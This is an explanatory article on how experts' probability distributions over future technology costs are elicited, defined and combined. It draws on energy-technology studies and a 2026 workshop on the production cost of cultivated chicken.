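# Expert elicitation of future technology costs: how beliefs are gathered, combined and used in a shared model

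## Why future technology costs are put to experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining an expert's probability distribution over an uncertain quantity, which shows the range of values the expert considers possible and how likely each part of that range is. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can yet measure. The future cost of a new technology is a common case. Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, review more than twenty elicitations on energy technologies, from solar panels to nuclear reactors. In 2026 The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, applied the method to the cost of cultivated meat.

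### Two estimates for cultivated meat

Producers grow cultivated meat from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. The cells live in a liquid medium that contains sugar, amino acids and growth factors, the proteins that signal cells to divide. Two published estimates of the meat's production cost differ roughly threefold. Both are techno-economic analyses, in which an engineer adds up the cost from the process design, the inputs and the equipment.

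Humbird (2021), in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, estimated the cost of wet cell mass from two processes. In a fed-batch process, operators fill a tank, let the cells multiply and then empty it, at a cost of $37 per kilogram (about $17 per pound). In perfusion, fresh medium flows through the tank while a filter holds the cells back, at a cost of $51 per kilogram (about $23 per pound). Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken*, also assumed perfusion but estimated a cost of $6.2 per pound, within the price range of organic chicken.

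Much of the difference comes from the cost of the medium. Amino acids make up $19 of Humbird's $37 per kilogram, plant and buildings $12, growth factors $3, and filters, power and labour $3. Nobody sells amino acids of the required purity in food-scale quantities, so Humbird had to project their prices. The Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, later gathered quotes from suppliers and found the projected prices two to ten times too high, according to The Unjournal's *Resources & Readings*. Halving the amino acid bill would lower Humbird's fed-batch cost to about $12.50 per pound, and cutting it to a tenth would lower the cost to about $9, which still leaves a gap of several dollars.

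The studies also differ on how densely cells can grow, which matters because denser cultures produce more meat from the same equipment. Humbird calculated that ammonia and carbon dioxide would stop a fed-batch culture in a 20,000-litre tank at about 110 grams of cells per litre, and that any culture thickens sharply beyond about 258 grams per litre. Pasitka and colleagues reported yields of 43% by weight, or about 430 grams per litre, from cultures that they harvested repeatedly for more than 20 days. They grew chicken cells, while Humbird modelled a generic mammalian cell.

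Financing explains little of the gap. Humbird charged 15% of the plant's price to each year of production, and Pasitka and colleagues charged 14.6%, according to The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison*, a largely AI-generated web page. The same page describes the $6 estimate as the cost of a product that is half plant-based, but this conflicts with its own figure for pure cell mass, $13.75 per kilogram, or $6.24 per pound. With smaller tanks and a different filter, Pasitka and colleagues' cost rises to $22.27 per kilogram. Humbird's fed-batch cost falls to $22 per kilogram if a cheap digest of soy protein can replace purified amino acids. Under these assumptions, both estimates are about $10 per pound.

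Both studies involved organisations with a stake in cultured meat. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of animal welfare work, paid for Humbird's. Fusaro reported in *Cultured Meat Continuous Manufacturing Process Developed in Israel* that the team behind the lower estimate came from Hebrew University and the company Believer Meats, which was then building a large plant in North Carolina. Believer Meats shut down in December 2025. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) cautions against treating such closures as proof that a cost analysis was right or wrong, because companies also fail because of a lack of funding or bad timing.

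Animal welfare donors must decide before the dispute is settled whether to support cultivated meat or proven work, such as campaigns that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Unjournal treats the production cost as the central question in that choice. If research money could make cultivated meat competitive, it might spare a great many animals. If cultivated meat is almost certain to succeed or fail regardless, The Unjournal reasons that extra money would probably do more good elsewhere.

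### Why nobody can simply measure the cost

No cultivated-meat plant of the relevant size exists. The largest, Vow's in Sydney, has 35,000 litres of capacity, according to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026). The plant in Pasitka and colleagues' analysis has 50,000 litres, and Humbird's model plant has about 650,000, more than eighteen times Vow's capacity.

Companies also keep much of what they know to themselves. Humbird found no public information on how the cells proposed for cultivated meat grow in a bioreactor, so he relied on the literature on hamster cells that drug manufacturers use. GFI's *Statement addressing TEA analyses* describes this reliance on public data as a limit of Humbird's work. GFI still lists equipment and facility costs among the things for which reliable figures are lacking. When The Unjournal brought industry practitioners together in May 2026, it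 kept their session off the record so that they could speak candidly.

The technology also keeps changing. Pasitka and colleagues used a medium that cost $0.63 per litre, and within a year or so several companies had announced media at $0.20 or less. At the workshop, the regulatory scientist Oana Kubinyecz described cell lines edited to make their own growth factors or do without them. If such lines work at scale, producers will not have to buy growth factors, a possibility that most published analyses leave out.

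The future cost also depends on investment. Humbird's fed-batch plant would cost $328 million to build, while the entire cultivated-meat industry raised $73.9 million in 2025, down from $139 million the year before. Whether anyone builds large plants and learns from running them depends partly on decisions that funders have yet to make, and they will make some of those decisions after seeing cost forecasts.

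### Three ways to estimate a future cost

*How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) compares the three common methods: engineering assessment, extrapolation from past costs, and expert elicitation.

An engineering assessment splits a technology into parts and prices each one, as both cultivated-meat studies do. The analyst needs a definite design and a price for every component, and learns which components matter most. But the method itself forecasts nothing, so someone still has to supply the future price of each part. An analyst who works from today's design may also overlook a radically different one. In a comment that The Unjournal quotes, David Manheim, a researcher who works on forecasting and elicitation, made the related point that techno-economic analyses are conditional estimates, not predictions. They estimate the cost if certain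 assumptions hold, but they don't estimate how likely those assumptions are.

Extrapolation needs a history instead of a design. The usual tool is the learning curve, which goes back to a study of aeroplane manufacture in 1936. It relates cost to cumulative production, meaning everything that producers have ever made:

C(Q) = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is Q₀, and b determines how fast the cost falls as cumulative production grows to Q. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fixed percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the experience rate. Some researchers use that term only for falls in price and write "learning rate" for falls in production cost, though many use the two interchangeably.

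Suppose a product costs $50 per kilogram and has an experience rate of 20%. One doubling brings the cost to $40, a second to $32 and a third to $25.60. The result is very sensitive to the rate. Gambhir and colleagues report that past studies of solar panels give rates from 10% to 47%. After the same three doublings, the cost would be about $36 at the lowest rate and below $8 at the highest. For onshore wind, some studies found a rate of −11%, which means that costs rose as production grew.

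Those technologies have decades of records, but for cultivated meat an analyst would have to guess the starting cost as well as the rate. Another weakness is that companies seldom publish their costs, so researchers often use prices, which also reflect competition and market conditions. Cost and production may also move together without one causing the other, and whatever lowered costs in the past may not do so in future.

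Expert elicitation requires people who know the technology well and can express what they know as probabilities, but it doesn't require a finished design or a long record of costs. Experts can weigh a laboratory result, a supply bottleneck and a shift in policy together, which no simple formula does. However, their answers can be biased, and their forecasts can miss a change of direction just as a trend line can. Expert forecasts of solar costs made before 2010 perhaps missed one.

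In practice the methods overlap. Humbird's engineering study, for example, extrapolates amino acid prices from a curve on which a tenfold larger market lowers the price by nearly three-quarters. Experts can also be asked about the components of an engineering model. Gambhir and colleagues see merit in such combinations, but find no firm basis yet for deciding how to combine the results.

### Stating a belief about cost as a probability

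A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.7 that cultivated chicken will cost less than $60 per kilogram in 2036. There are no past cases to count, so the 0.7 is a measure of how strongly the expert expects this. Another expert may look at the same evidence and answer 0.4 without making an arithmetic error.

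Experts usually describe a range of possible costs by giving percentiles. A percentile, or quantile, is a value that the cost has a stated probability of falling below. In The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026), Zhuoran Du of the University of New South Wales put the cost in 2036 at $50 per kilogram, with an 80% interval from $30 to $80. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so Du saw a one in ten chance that the cost would be below $30 and the same chance that it would be above $80. If $50 is the 50th percentile, or median, Du thought the cost was equally likely to be above or below it.

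The cumulative distribution presents the same information in the form of a curve. For each cost, it gives the probability that the true cost is at or below that figure. Du's curve passes through 0.1 at $30, 0.5 at $50 and 0.9 at $80. The probability that the true cost lies between two values is the difference between the curve's heights at those values, so the chance of a cost between $30 and $50 is 0.5 − 0.1, or 40%.

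Three points do not determine the rest of the curve, so analysts often fill it in with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a normal bell curve. This distribution excludes negative costs, and its long upper tail allows for a cost that turns out to be double the expected figure. It also treats equal ratios alike, so the cost is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Du's answer fits this shape well because the median is 1.67 times the lower bound and the upper bound is 1.6 times the median. A lognormal distribution with 10th and 90th percentiles at $30 and $80 per kilogram has a median of $49 and gives a probability of about 4% that the cost will be below $25, which Humbird proposed as a rough limit of affordability.

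Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an expert gives 80% intervals for the costs of fifty technologies, about forty should contain the true cost. If only twenty do, the intervals are too narrow and the expert is overconfident. A single forecast can't show whether a person is well calibrated. Verdolini and colleagues note that people have tended to give ranges that are too narrow across many studies, and this is also true of experts.

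The cultivated-meat workshop gives some reason to worry about this. Participants' estimates differed by a factor of four or more, often with tight intervals around them. The Unjournal attributed the spread to real disagreement about the technology rather than poor calibration, but it may well reflect both. When two experts' intervals do not overlap, at least one interval will miss the true cost.

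### From hurricanes to cultivated meat

Formal elicitation developed alongside decision analysis, the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Its pioneers worked in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly on decisions about extreme events. In 1972, for example, Ronald Howard and colleagues studied whether to seed hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. Practitioners at first thought elicitation collected knowledge that experts already had. By 1990, Granger Morgan and Max Henrion were arguing that it also helps experts form a probability distribution, since few people already have one.

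Energy researchers took up the method on a larger scale in the following decades. In 2007 the US National Research Council recommended that the Department of Energy use it when choosing which research programmes to fund. Groups at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts, Carnegie Mellon and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei in Italy then asked experts to estimate the future costs of solar power, nuclear power, biofuels, carbon capture and other technologies. Some results directly inform how to split a budget, for example between solar cells and the inverters that connect them to the grid. Others are inputs to models of the whole economy, where cheap solar power makes storage more valuable and cheap nuclear power makes carbon capture less valuable.

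The Unjournal applied expert elicitation to cultivated meat in a workshop on 8 May 2026, which focused on the cost of cultured chicken in 2036. The 24 participants included engineers, company staff and people who had written cost analyses. The Unjournal has published individual answers with the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can examine each one.

### What experts can add, and when

Verdolini and colleagues describe what expert elicitation adds to past data. Experts know of results that have not yet been published, and they can judge technologies too new to have a cost history. They can also anticipate a change in the trend. For example, the cost of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol began to fall much faster after 1985, so a forecast from the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic. Experts can separate the effect of spending on early research from the effect of spending on pilot plants.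 Their ranges describe uncertainty about the future, whereas the ranges around an extrapolation usually reflect the scatter in past data.

All this depends on the experts having knowledge that can "support informed judgment and prediction about the issues of interest", a condition Morgan stated in 2014. Knowing a field well is not always enough. Gambhir and colleagues, drawing on Morgan, note that experts are less likely to have genuine predictive ability as questions move from established science towards the behaviour of people and societies.

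The cost of cultivated meat depends partly on questions that bioprocess engineers have good grounds to judge, such as how densely cells can grow and what the growth medium will cost. Even on these questions, the evidence has gaps. Elliot Swartz of GFI told the workshop that hardly any published study measures how much feed the cells need per kilogram of meat. The cost in 2036 also depends on whether investors will pay for a $328 million plant, and an engineer may have no special insight into that.

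## Defining the cost that experts are asked about

Two engineers who agree about a technology can still give different costs if only one of them counts the factory building. Analysts therefore define what the cost includes before asking experts for probabilities.

### The clarity test

The usual standard for a question is the clarity test, which Ronald Howard set out in 1988. As Verdolini and colleagues describe it, a question passes if everyone could agree on the answer after the event. "What will cultivated meat cost in 2036?" fails because in 2036 one person could correctly cite a supermarket price and another the accounts of the cheapest factory.

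The question "How many tonnes of cultivated meat will companies sell in 2036?" still needs a rule for counting a nugget that is half plant protein. The research organisation Rethink Priorities faced this problem when it forecast production volumes in 2021. Its *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* counts a product only if more than 51% of the product's meat comes from cultured animal cells.

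Even a precise question can be hard to settle if companies keep their costs secret. David Reinstein, who organised The Unjournal's workshop, planned to settle the public forecasting version of its cost question himself, using language models as one source of evidence. *Is Cultured Meat Commercially Viable?* (Reinstein and Meader, 2025) also advises forecasters to choose the most useful interpretation of a question rather than search its wording for loopholes. This advice helps only if forecasters agree on which interpretation is most useful.

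Another option is to ask forecasters what the experts will believe. Metaculus' *Predict the experts beliefs over cost of cultured meat by 2051* (2025) closes at the end of 2026, and its organisers plan to settle it ten days later, about 25 years before anyone could observe the cost. The question passes the clarity test, but a correct forecast shows only that someone predicted the experts' opinion, and the experts could still be wrong about the cost.

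### Choices that change the figure

Asking experts about average production cost avoids two problems with asking about price. Reinstein and Meader point out that a low price could reflect either mass adoption or a monopolist with few sales whose customers would leave if the price rose. Rethink Priorities also distrusted restaurant and shop prices, because investors can fund a company to sell small amounts at a loss. Average cost still gives some information about price. If new firms can enter a market freely, competition pushes the price towards the average cost of an efficient producer. If a few firms dominate, they can charge more, so average cost is a lower bound on price.

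**Capital.** Average cost includes a share of the price of the plant, while marginal cost covers only what it takes to produce one more kilogram. Analysts usually turn the price of a plant into an equal yearly charge:

Annual charge = K × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here K is the price of the plant, r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the plant's life in years. Suppose a plant costs $300 million, lasts 20 years and produces 10 million kilograms a year. If investors require 8%, the charge is about $3.06 per kilogram. If they require 15%, it is about $4.79 with the same cells and tanks.

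**Average or cheapest plant.** Suppose the world has two plants in 2036. One makes 20,000 tonnes a year at $15 per kilogram and the other 3,000 tonnes at $45. The lowest cost is $15, the simple average is $30, and the average weighted by output is about $18.90. Techno-economic analyses usually describe one efficient plant, so an expert who relies on them may give a figure near $15 when the analyst wanted an average.

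The currency year matters because, with inflation of 2.5% a year, a cost of $20 in 2025 dollars is about $26 in 2036 dollars. Reinstein and Meader chose 2025 dollars but also considered stating the cost relative to that of ordinary chicken, which might be more useful if the economy changes greatly.

**Target year.** Energy elicitations have used target years from 2020 to 2050. For a young technology, the target year can matter more than any other choice in defining the cost. Metaculus' *Average production cost of cultured chicken* forecast $75 per kilogram for the end of 2031 and $15.50 for the end of 2051.

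### Total costs and components

In energy, the most common total is the levelized cost of electricity, which is the cost of building and running a power source over its lifetime divided by all the electricity it produces. Analysts can use it to compare a solar farm, which costs a lot to build and little to run, with a gas plant, whose costs also include fuel.

Even cost figures in the same unit may cover different things. Verdolini and colleagues converted the results of many elicitations to dollars per kilowatt-hour, but warn against comparing them across technologies. Their solar figures include everything except the cost of connecting panels to the grid. The nuclear figures cover only construction, without fuel, operation or waste storage, and the bioenergy figures leave out fuel. The solar figures also assume that panels produce 12% of their theoretical maximum over a year. If the same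 panels produced 18.5%, as they might in a sunnier place, their electricity would cost about 35% less.

Policymakers and donors usually need a total cost, but it depends on both engineering and economics. Someone who knows how a solar cell degrades may know little about interest rates or the price of land. Analysts can instead ask about components, and in some energy studies they asked about details as specific as the concentration of the chemical that captures carbon dioxide. Researchers at Harvard asked separately about the cost and lifetime of solar modules and of inverters, while those at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM) asked for the levelized cost.

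Questions about components suit engineers better, but a useful estimate of the total may require many of them, and experts have limited time. The analyst must also combine the answers in a model, which adds assumptions the experts never saw.

Analysts also have to decide how broadly to define the technology. Some nuclear studies asked separately about large current-generation reactors, large next-generation reactors and small modular reactors. Other energy studies asked about a whole class, such as carbon capture. Still others asked only about the variant that each expert thought most commercially promising, so two experts may have given costs for different variants.

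### Conditioning assumptions

A conditioning assumption is a state of the world that the expert is told to take as given, such as a carbon tax, the price of an input or the rate of economic growth. In energy elicitations, the most important is public spending on research, development and demonstration. Of the studies that Verdolini and colleagues review, 21 state a budget for this spending and five do not.

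Verdolini and colleagues sorted the budgets into low, medium and high, but these labels mean very different things in different studies. The table gives two examples, in millions of 2010 dollars.

| Research group | Bioelectricity: low / medium / high | Nuclear: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts | 15 / 50 / 150 | 40 / 480 / 1,980 |
| Harvard | 214 / 585 / 5,850 (includes biofuels) | 466 / 1,883 / 18,833 |
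| FEEM | 169 / 254 / 338 | 800 / 1,514 / 15,140 |

For bioelectricity, the high budget at Massachusetts is smaller than the low budget at FEEM. Harvard's high budget is 39 times the one at Massachusetts, though it also pays for biofuels. To set the budgets, some analysts considered how many laboratories could use the money, and others asked each expert to recommend an amount.

Experts generally expect more research to lower costs slightly. Verdolini and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis in which moving from the low to the high research budget lowered median costs by about 4% for solar power, 2% for bioenergy, and 1% for nuclear power and biofuels. These percentages don't show where an extra dollar would lower costs most, because the budgets behind them differ so much. The effect is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, and a bigger budget did not consistently narrow the ranges they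 gave. Very few studies covered the effects of a drastic budget cut.

If the analyst states no budget, each expert has to imagine the possible budgets and average over them. Suppose two engineers agree that cultivated chicken has a 60% chance of costing less than $25 per kilogram with generous funding and a 10% chance without it. The first thinks generous funding is 70% likely, so her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The second thinks generous funding is 20% likely, which gives an overall probability of 20%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about the funding, though they seem to disagree about the technology.

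Stating every condition would solve this problem but would require many more questions. With three budgets, two carbon taxes and two growth rates, an expert would have to give twelve distributions instead of one. Analysts therefore usually fix the one or two conditions that matter most to the decision and let the experts make their own assumptions about the rest.

For cultivated meat, the condition that matters most to donors is investment. Reinstein and Meader first asked how the cost would vary with investment, and drafted a question about the cost after low, medium or high cumulative investment. The workshop's main question doesn't specify a level of investment, so participants had to average over possible levels of future funding themselves.

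Reinstein and Meader acknowledge that even the drafted version would not have isolated the effect of investment, though they think it plausibly comes close. Investors put more into a technology that is going well, so high investment is partly a sign that costs have already fallen. An expert could expect low costs in a world of high investment without believing that extra investment would lower them much.

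### Whether AI speeds up the research

A forecast for 2036 also depends on how much AI accelerates research before then. Rethink Priorities told its forecasters to assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that reshapes the whole economy, would not arrive before the questions resolved. It first stated this condition only in the methods section. After a reader objected that the estimates would be very different if the forecasters used their own expectations about AI, Rethink Priorities moved the condition to the key takeaways.

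The author still defended the assumption because the forecasts were meant for funders, who have little reason to pay for cultivated meat if AI is about to solve the problem anyway. This is a good reason to ask the conditional question, but the answer then applies only to futures that meet the condition. It also leaves open what funders should do if AI speeds up research without solving everything, which could make their money more valuable.

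Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, look only about five years ahead because transformative AI becomes too likely over longer periods. In that time, they expect that AI could help design growth media and cell lines and keep cells healthy in larger tanks, but they lean towards thinking it won't make plants and equipment cheaper. An assumption about AI may therefore change an expert's view of media costs much more than their view of capital costs. Moulange and McAuliffe also find that a shortage of shared data already keeps the industry from using existing tools.

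Assuming that everything else stays the same is risky too. The post *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove the obstacles to cultivated meat, and mostly assumes that today's political institutions remain in place. A reader objected that AI able to do most human work would also transform politics and the economy, and wrote, "Predicting that nothing will change is still a prediction!" The author replied that institutions and consumer tastes might change slowly, and that holding them fixed made practical conclusions possible.

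The Unjournal's question is about 2036, well beyond the five years that Moulange and McAuliffe were willing to cover, and its definitions do not mention AI. Some participants may have assumed that research would continue at its usual pace while others expected AI to speed it up, and their answers don't show who assumed what. Asking for the cost both with and without a specified amount of acceleration would remove this ambiguity, but every expert would have to give a second distribution.

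### The cultivated-meat question

The main question in The Unjournal's form, *Cultivated Meat Pivotal Questions*, is about "the average production cost (per edible kg) of cultured chicken meat in 2036", taken "across all large-scale plants in the world". Large-scale plants are those that produce more than 2,000 tonnes a year. Experts give the cost in 2025 dollars, adjusted for consumer price inflation.

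The Unjournal defines average production cost as a yearly capital charge plus all operating costs, divided by the kilograms of edible meat produced that year. The capital charge is the one that a new firm entering the market would face, adjusted for risk. Operating costs include the growth medium, utilities, consumables, labour, maintenance and plant overhead. The definition leaves out:

- past research and the cost of regulatory approval
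- corporate overhead, taxes, duties and profits
- making the meat into products such as nuggets
- packaging, marketing, distribution and retail markups

Experts count the weight of the meat alone, excluding any plant ingredients added later. The Unjournal chose chicken because it matters most for animal welfare, but experts could start from an estimate for beef or generic mammalian cells and explain how they converted it to an estimate for chicken.

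These definitions settle most of the choices above, but they don't specify whether plants in the average are weighted equally or by output. On its page of published answers, The Unjournal also labels each figure a "competitive cost estimate", which sounds more like the cost at an efficient plant than an average over all plants.

The definition differs more in The Unjournal's *CM Workshop · Beliefs Analysis*, a working page for analysing the answers. There, the cost is for a kilogram of undifferentiated cell biomass (cells that have not yet developed into muscle or fat), measured as wet weight at harvest and "assuming large-scale commercial production is achieved".

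A kilogram of wet cells may not be the same as a kilogram of edible meat. Some weight may be lost in processing, and the amount of water in the cells affects how much food a kilogram contains. The Unjournal's *Model Limits & Critique* lists this mismatch as a structural problem. A product that resembles a chicken breast also needs a scaffold, a structure on which the cells grow into tissue. The Unjournal's *Cultured Chicken Production Cost Model* (2026) puts the extra cost of structured products at $2 to $15 per kilogram and leaves it out by default.

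The participants' explanations suggest that they did not all price the same thing. Stefano Lattanzi of the Italian company Bruno Cell, who gave the highest estimate, cited scaffolding as one reason. Zhuoran Du included research and development, which the form's definition excludes. Andrew Stout, a researcher at Tufts University, calculated the cost of growth medium for a specific process and then doubled it to cover equipment and harvesting. Some of the spread in the answers may therefore come from different definitions rather than different beliefs about the technology.

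The component questions have similar problems. The table compares the wording on the form with the way The Unjournal stored the answers.

| Component | Wording on the form | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factors | Average cost per gram of growth factors | Dollars per kilogram of meat |
| Cell density | Highest density in a 20,000-litre bioreactor | Kilograms per cubic metre per day |
| Growth medium | Cost of cell media per kilogram of meat | Dollars per kilogram of meat, basal medium only |

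Reinstein and Meader chose a price per gram for growth factors so that experts would not have to consider how much different cells consume. According to the notes in The Unjournal's cost model, Pasitka and colleagues' analysis implies about 0.00187 grams of growth factors per kilogram of cells. At that rate, an answer of "5" would add about one cent to the cost of a kilogram of meat if it meant dollars per gram of growth factors, and five dollars if it meant dollars per kilogram of meat.

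The form's wording on cell density refers to a concentration, which The Unjournal's *Technical Reference* measures in grams of cells per litre at harvest, but the stored figure is a production rate. In Stout's process, the tank holds 75 grams per litre and workers harvest half of it every day, so it produces 37.5 kilograms per cubic metre per day. A tank with the same density that took ten days to fill and empty would produce only 7.5 kilograms per cubic metre per day. The form also requests the highest density anyone achieves, while the stored answers are low, central and high estimates of productivity.

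The third mismatch could lead to double counting. Basal medium excludes growth factors, so an expert who included them in its cost and also priced them separately would make the total too high.

The available wording of the form dates from March 2026, when The Unjournal was still refining the questions. Participants answered in May, when the form may have used units that match the stored answers. Stout's comment about daily harvests fits a question about productivity better than one about density. But anyone who reuses the answers needs the exact wording that each participant saw.

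Participants also pointed out unclear wording. Elliot Swartz of GFI wrote that the question of how many companies will design and build their own bioreactors "needs clarification", because many companies will probably contribute to the design without building anything. Another question was whether most cultivated meat will use hydrolysates, cheap digests of protein, in place of purified amino acids. Claire Bomkamp, also of GFI, expected producers to use substantial amounts of both, in a ratio that could be 30 to 70 or the reverse. One expert might count such a mixture as a yes and another as a no.

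### Costs at plants that may never exist

The main question has an answer only if at least one plant above 2,000 tonnes a year exists in 2036. This creates a selection effect, because companies are more likely to build such plants if costs have fallen, so the plants whose costs count are not a representative sample of what might have happened.

Suppose an expert thinks the technical problems are equally likely to turn out easy, in which case a large plant could produce meat for $15 per kilogram, or hard, in which case it would cost $60. Investors build large plants in 80% of the easy cases but only 10% of the hard ones. The probability that large plants exist is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%, and the problems were easy in eight out of nine of those cases. The expected cost at plants that exist is therefore $20 per kilogram, whereas the expected cost at a plant built regardless of the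 prospects would be $37.50.

Both figures follow from the same beliefs, and the phrase "assuming large-scale commercial production is achieved" could refer to either. An expert might take the assumption as evidence that development has gone well and answer $20, or as an instruction to imagine a plant however well the technology has developed and answer $37.50. The gap between the two answers is smaller if governments subsidise plants or investors build them too early, because expensive plants would then exist too.

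In either reading, the answer is a conditional cost. To find the chance that large plants exist and also produce meat below some cost x, a reader needs a second probability:

P(large plants exist and cost ≤ x) = P(cost ≤ x, given that large plants exist) × P(large plants exist)

Rethink Priorities' forecasters gave a 15% chance that companies would sell more than 100,000 tonnes of cultivated meat in a year before the end of 2031, and a 6% chance that they would do so at an average wholesale price below $10 per kilogram. If sales reach that volume, the chance of a price below $10 is therefore about 40%. Someone who mistook the 40% for the unconditional chance of reaching both that volume and that price would overestimate it by a factor of almost seven.

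A question about volume avoids this problem because the answer is zero if nobody builds a plant. Reinstein and Meader still preferred to ask about cost, since volume also depends on consumers, population and other factors on which the engineering studies offer little help. They drafted separate questions about total investment and tonnes sold, but the form contains neither. It also has no question about the probability that large plants will exist in 2036, so a donor who wants to use the cost estimates must find that probability elsewhere.

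## Turning an expert's uncertainty into a probability distribution

Once the question is clear, the expert has to answer it with probabilities. Few experts have a distribution already in mind, and the same expert can give different distributions depending on how they are asked.

### An interview about gas turbines

Bistline (2014), in *Energy technology expert elicitations*, describes one procedure in full. He interviewed four American experts about how efficient a commercially viable gas-fired power plant would be in 2025, meaning what share of the fuel's energy it would turn into electricity. He asked about efficiency rather than cost so that the experts could stay within their own field. The interviews lasted three hours on average, although they covered only this one quantity, with and without extra research funding.

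Each expert received a packet beforehand that defined the quantity they would estimate and described common biases. At the interview, Bistline explained how he would use the results, and then he and the expert talked at length about the past and future of gas turbines. They settled the exact definition of the quantity, and the expert explained which evidence seemed most convincing.

Such a conversation can also show that the expert cannot judge the quantity at all. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of how bacteria spread during chicken processing. The experts knew too little about the coefficients in the analysts' model, so the analysts asked about quantities the experts did know and calculated the coefficients from the answers.

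Bistline then asked the experts warm-up questions with known answers, first on general knowledge and later on gas turbines. They gave a 10th and a 90th percentile for each answer, so the true value should have fallen outside their range about one time in five. In three of the four cases, it fell outside more than twice that often.

For the real question, Bistline first asked the expert for the lowest and highest credible efficiency. The expert then had to suppose that the true figure lay outside that range and explain how this could have happened. In one session, Bistline asked a question in three different ways before the expert thought of injecting supercritical water into the combustor and raised the estimate.

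Bistline then asked for probabilities, mostly by naming an efficiency and asking how likely the true figure was to be at or below it. He checked the answers by naming a probability and asking for the corresponding efficiency. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of an efficiency below 60%, but later gives 58% as the median. These answers conflict because a median of 58% implies at least a 50% chance of a figure below 60%. Bistline learned from an inconsistency of this kind that one expert had misunderstood cumulative probabilities. He thinks this mistake is harder to catch without a face-to-face interview.

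He also asked for reasons for and against each judgement. A spreadsheet plotted the answers immediately, so the expert could look at the curve and change it.

### Why ranges come out too narrow

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first number one considers. An expert who starts with a best guess of $30 may work outwards from it to set upper and lower limits, and stop too soon. Bistline's experts said that, without his questions, they would have picked one value and worked outwards from it.

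The anchor can also come from someone else, such as a published estimate or a colleague's answer. To avoid this, The Unjournal withheld the distribution of answers after its workshop until participants had submitted or revised their own. But the same web page already gave individual answers of $25, $60 and $100 per kilogram, so anyone who read it before answering could still have been anchored by them.

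Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and university students about both the technology industry and the students' university. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower. These differences had opposite effects on how often the ranges contained the true value, and they cancelled out, leaving the experts about as overconfident as the novices.

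A one-sided search for evidence may be another cause. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) summarises experiments from 1980 in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people choose between two answers to a question and state their confidence. Participants were grossly overconfident when they felt very sure. Their confidence fell when the researchers told them to consider evidence against their choice first. This supports Bistline's practice of asking for opposing reasons, although choosing between two answers is much simpler than forecasting a cost.

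Warning experts about overconfidence may not be enough, because people who know about the bias can still show it. Verdolini and colleagues note that overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks when people repeat a task with continuous feedback. An expert who forecasts what a technology will cost in 2036 has to wait ten years for the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get every day.

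### Percentiles, probabilities and counters

Analysts can ask an expert for percentiles of a technology's future cost, such as the value it has a 10% chance of falling below, or for the probability that the cost will be below a given value, such as $25. Of the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues review, 46% used only percentiles, 36% used only probabilities and 18% used both.

Percentile questions are more prone to overconfidence, with experts giving ranges that leave out much of the real uncertainty. With probability questions, the costs the analyst chooses can anchor the expert's answers and may also miss most of the distribution. If an analyst asks for the probability that the cost will be below $10, $20 and $30, an expert who expects a cost between $60 and $150 will give three answers near zero, and the analyst will learn almost nothing about which costs the expert considers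 likely.

Asking both kinds of question exposes contradictions but takes longer, so a study can cover fewer quantities. The solar study at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei asked both kinds about a single total cost, while Harvard's asked only for percentiles but covered several components.

A third method is to have the expert place counters in the columns of a chart, where each column represents a range of costs. With 20 counters, each one stands for a probability of 5%. Suppose an expert places them like this:

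| Cost per kilogram | Counters | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| $20–30 | 5 | 25% | 35% |
| $30–40 | 6 | 30% | 65% |
| $40–60 | 4 | 20% | 85% |
| $60–100 | 2 | 10% | 95% |
| Above $100 | 1 | 5% | 100% |

The 10th percentile is $20. If the probability is spread evenly within each column, the median is $35 and the 90th percentile is $80. The expert doesn't have to name any percentiles and can see the shape of the distribution while building it. However, 20 counters cannot represent a probability of 1%, and the analyst has to choose the columns. If the last column ended at $100, the expert would have nowhere to put the final counter. Asking for the extremes first helps the analyst make the chart wide enough.

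### What the experiments support

*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment by Soll and Klayman in which people were less overconfident when they gave two separate bounds, each with a 90% chance of being on the correct side of the truth, than when they gave an 80% interval in one step. Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they consider each bound in turn. Matthew Mandelkern, co-author of an essay on overconfidence, cites a comparison in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people were asked for the whole range at once and 57% when they were asked for each bound separately. The two questions are logically equivalent, so when intervals miss the truth too often, this is partly because of how the analyst asked.

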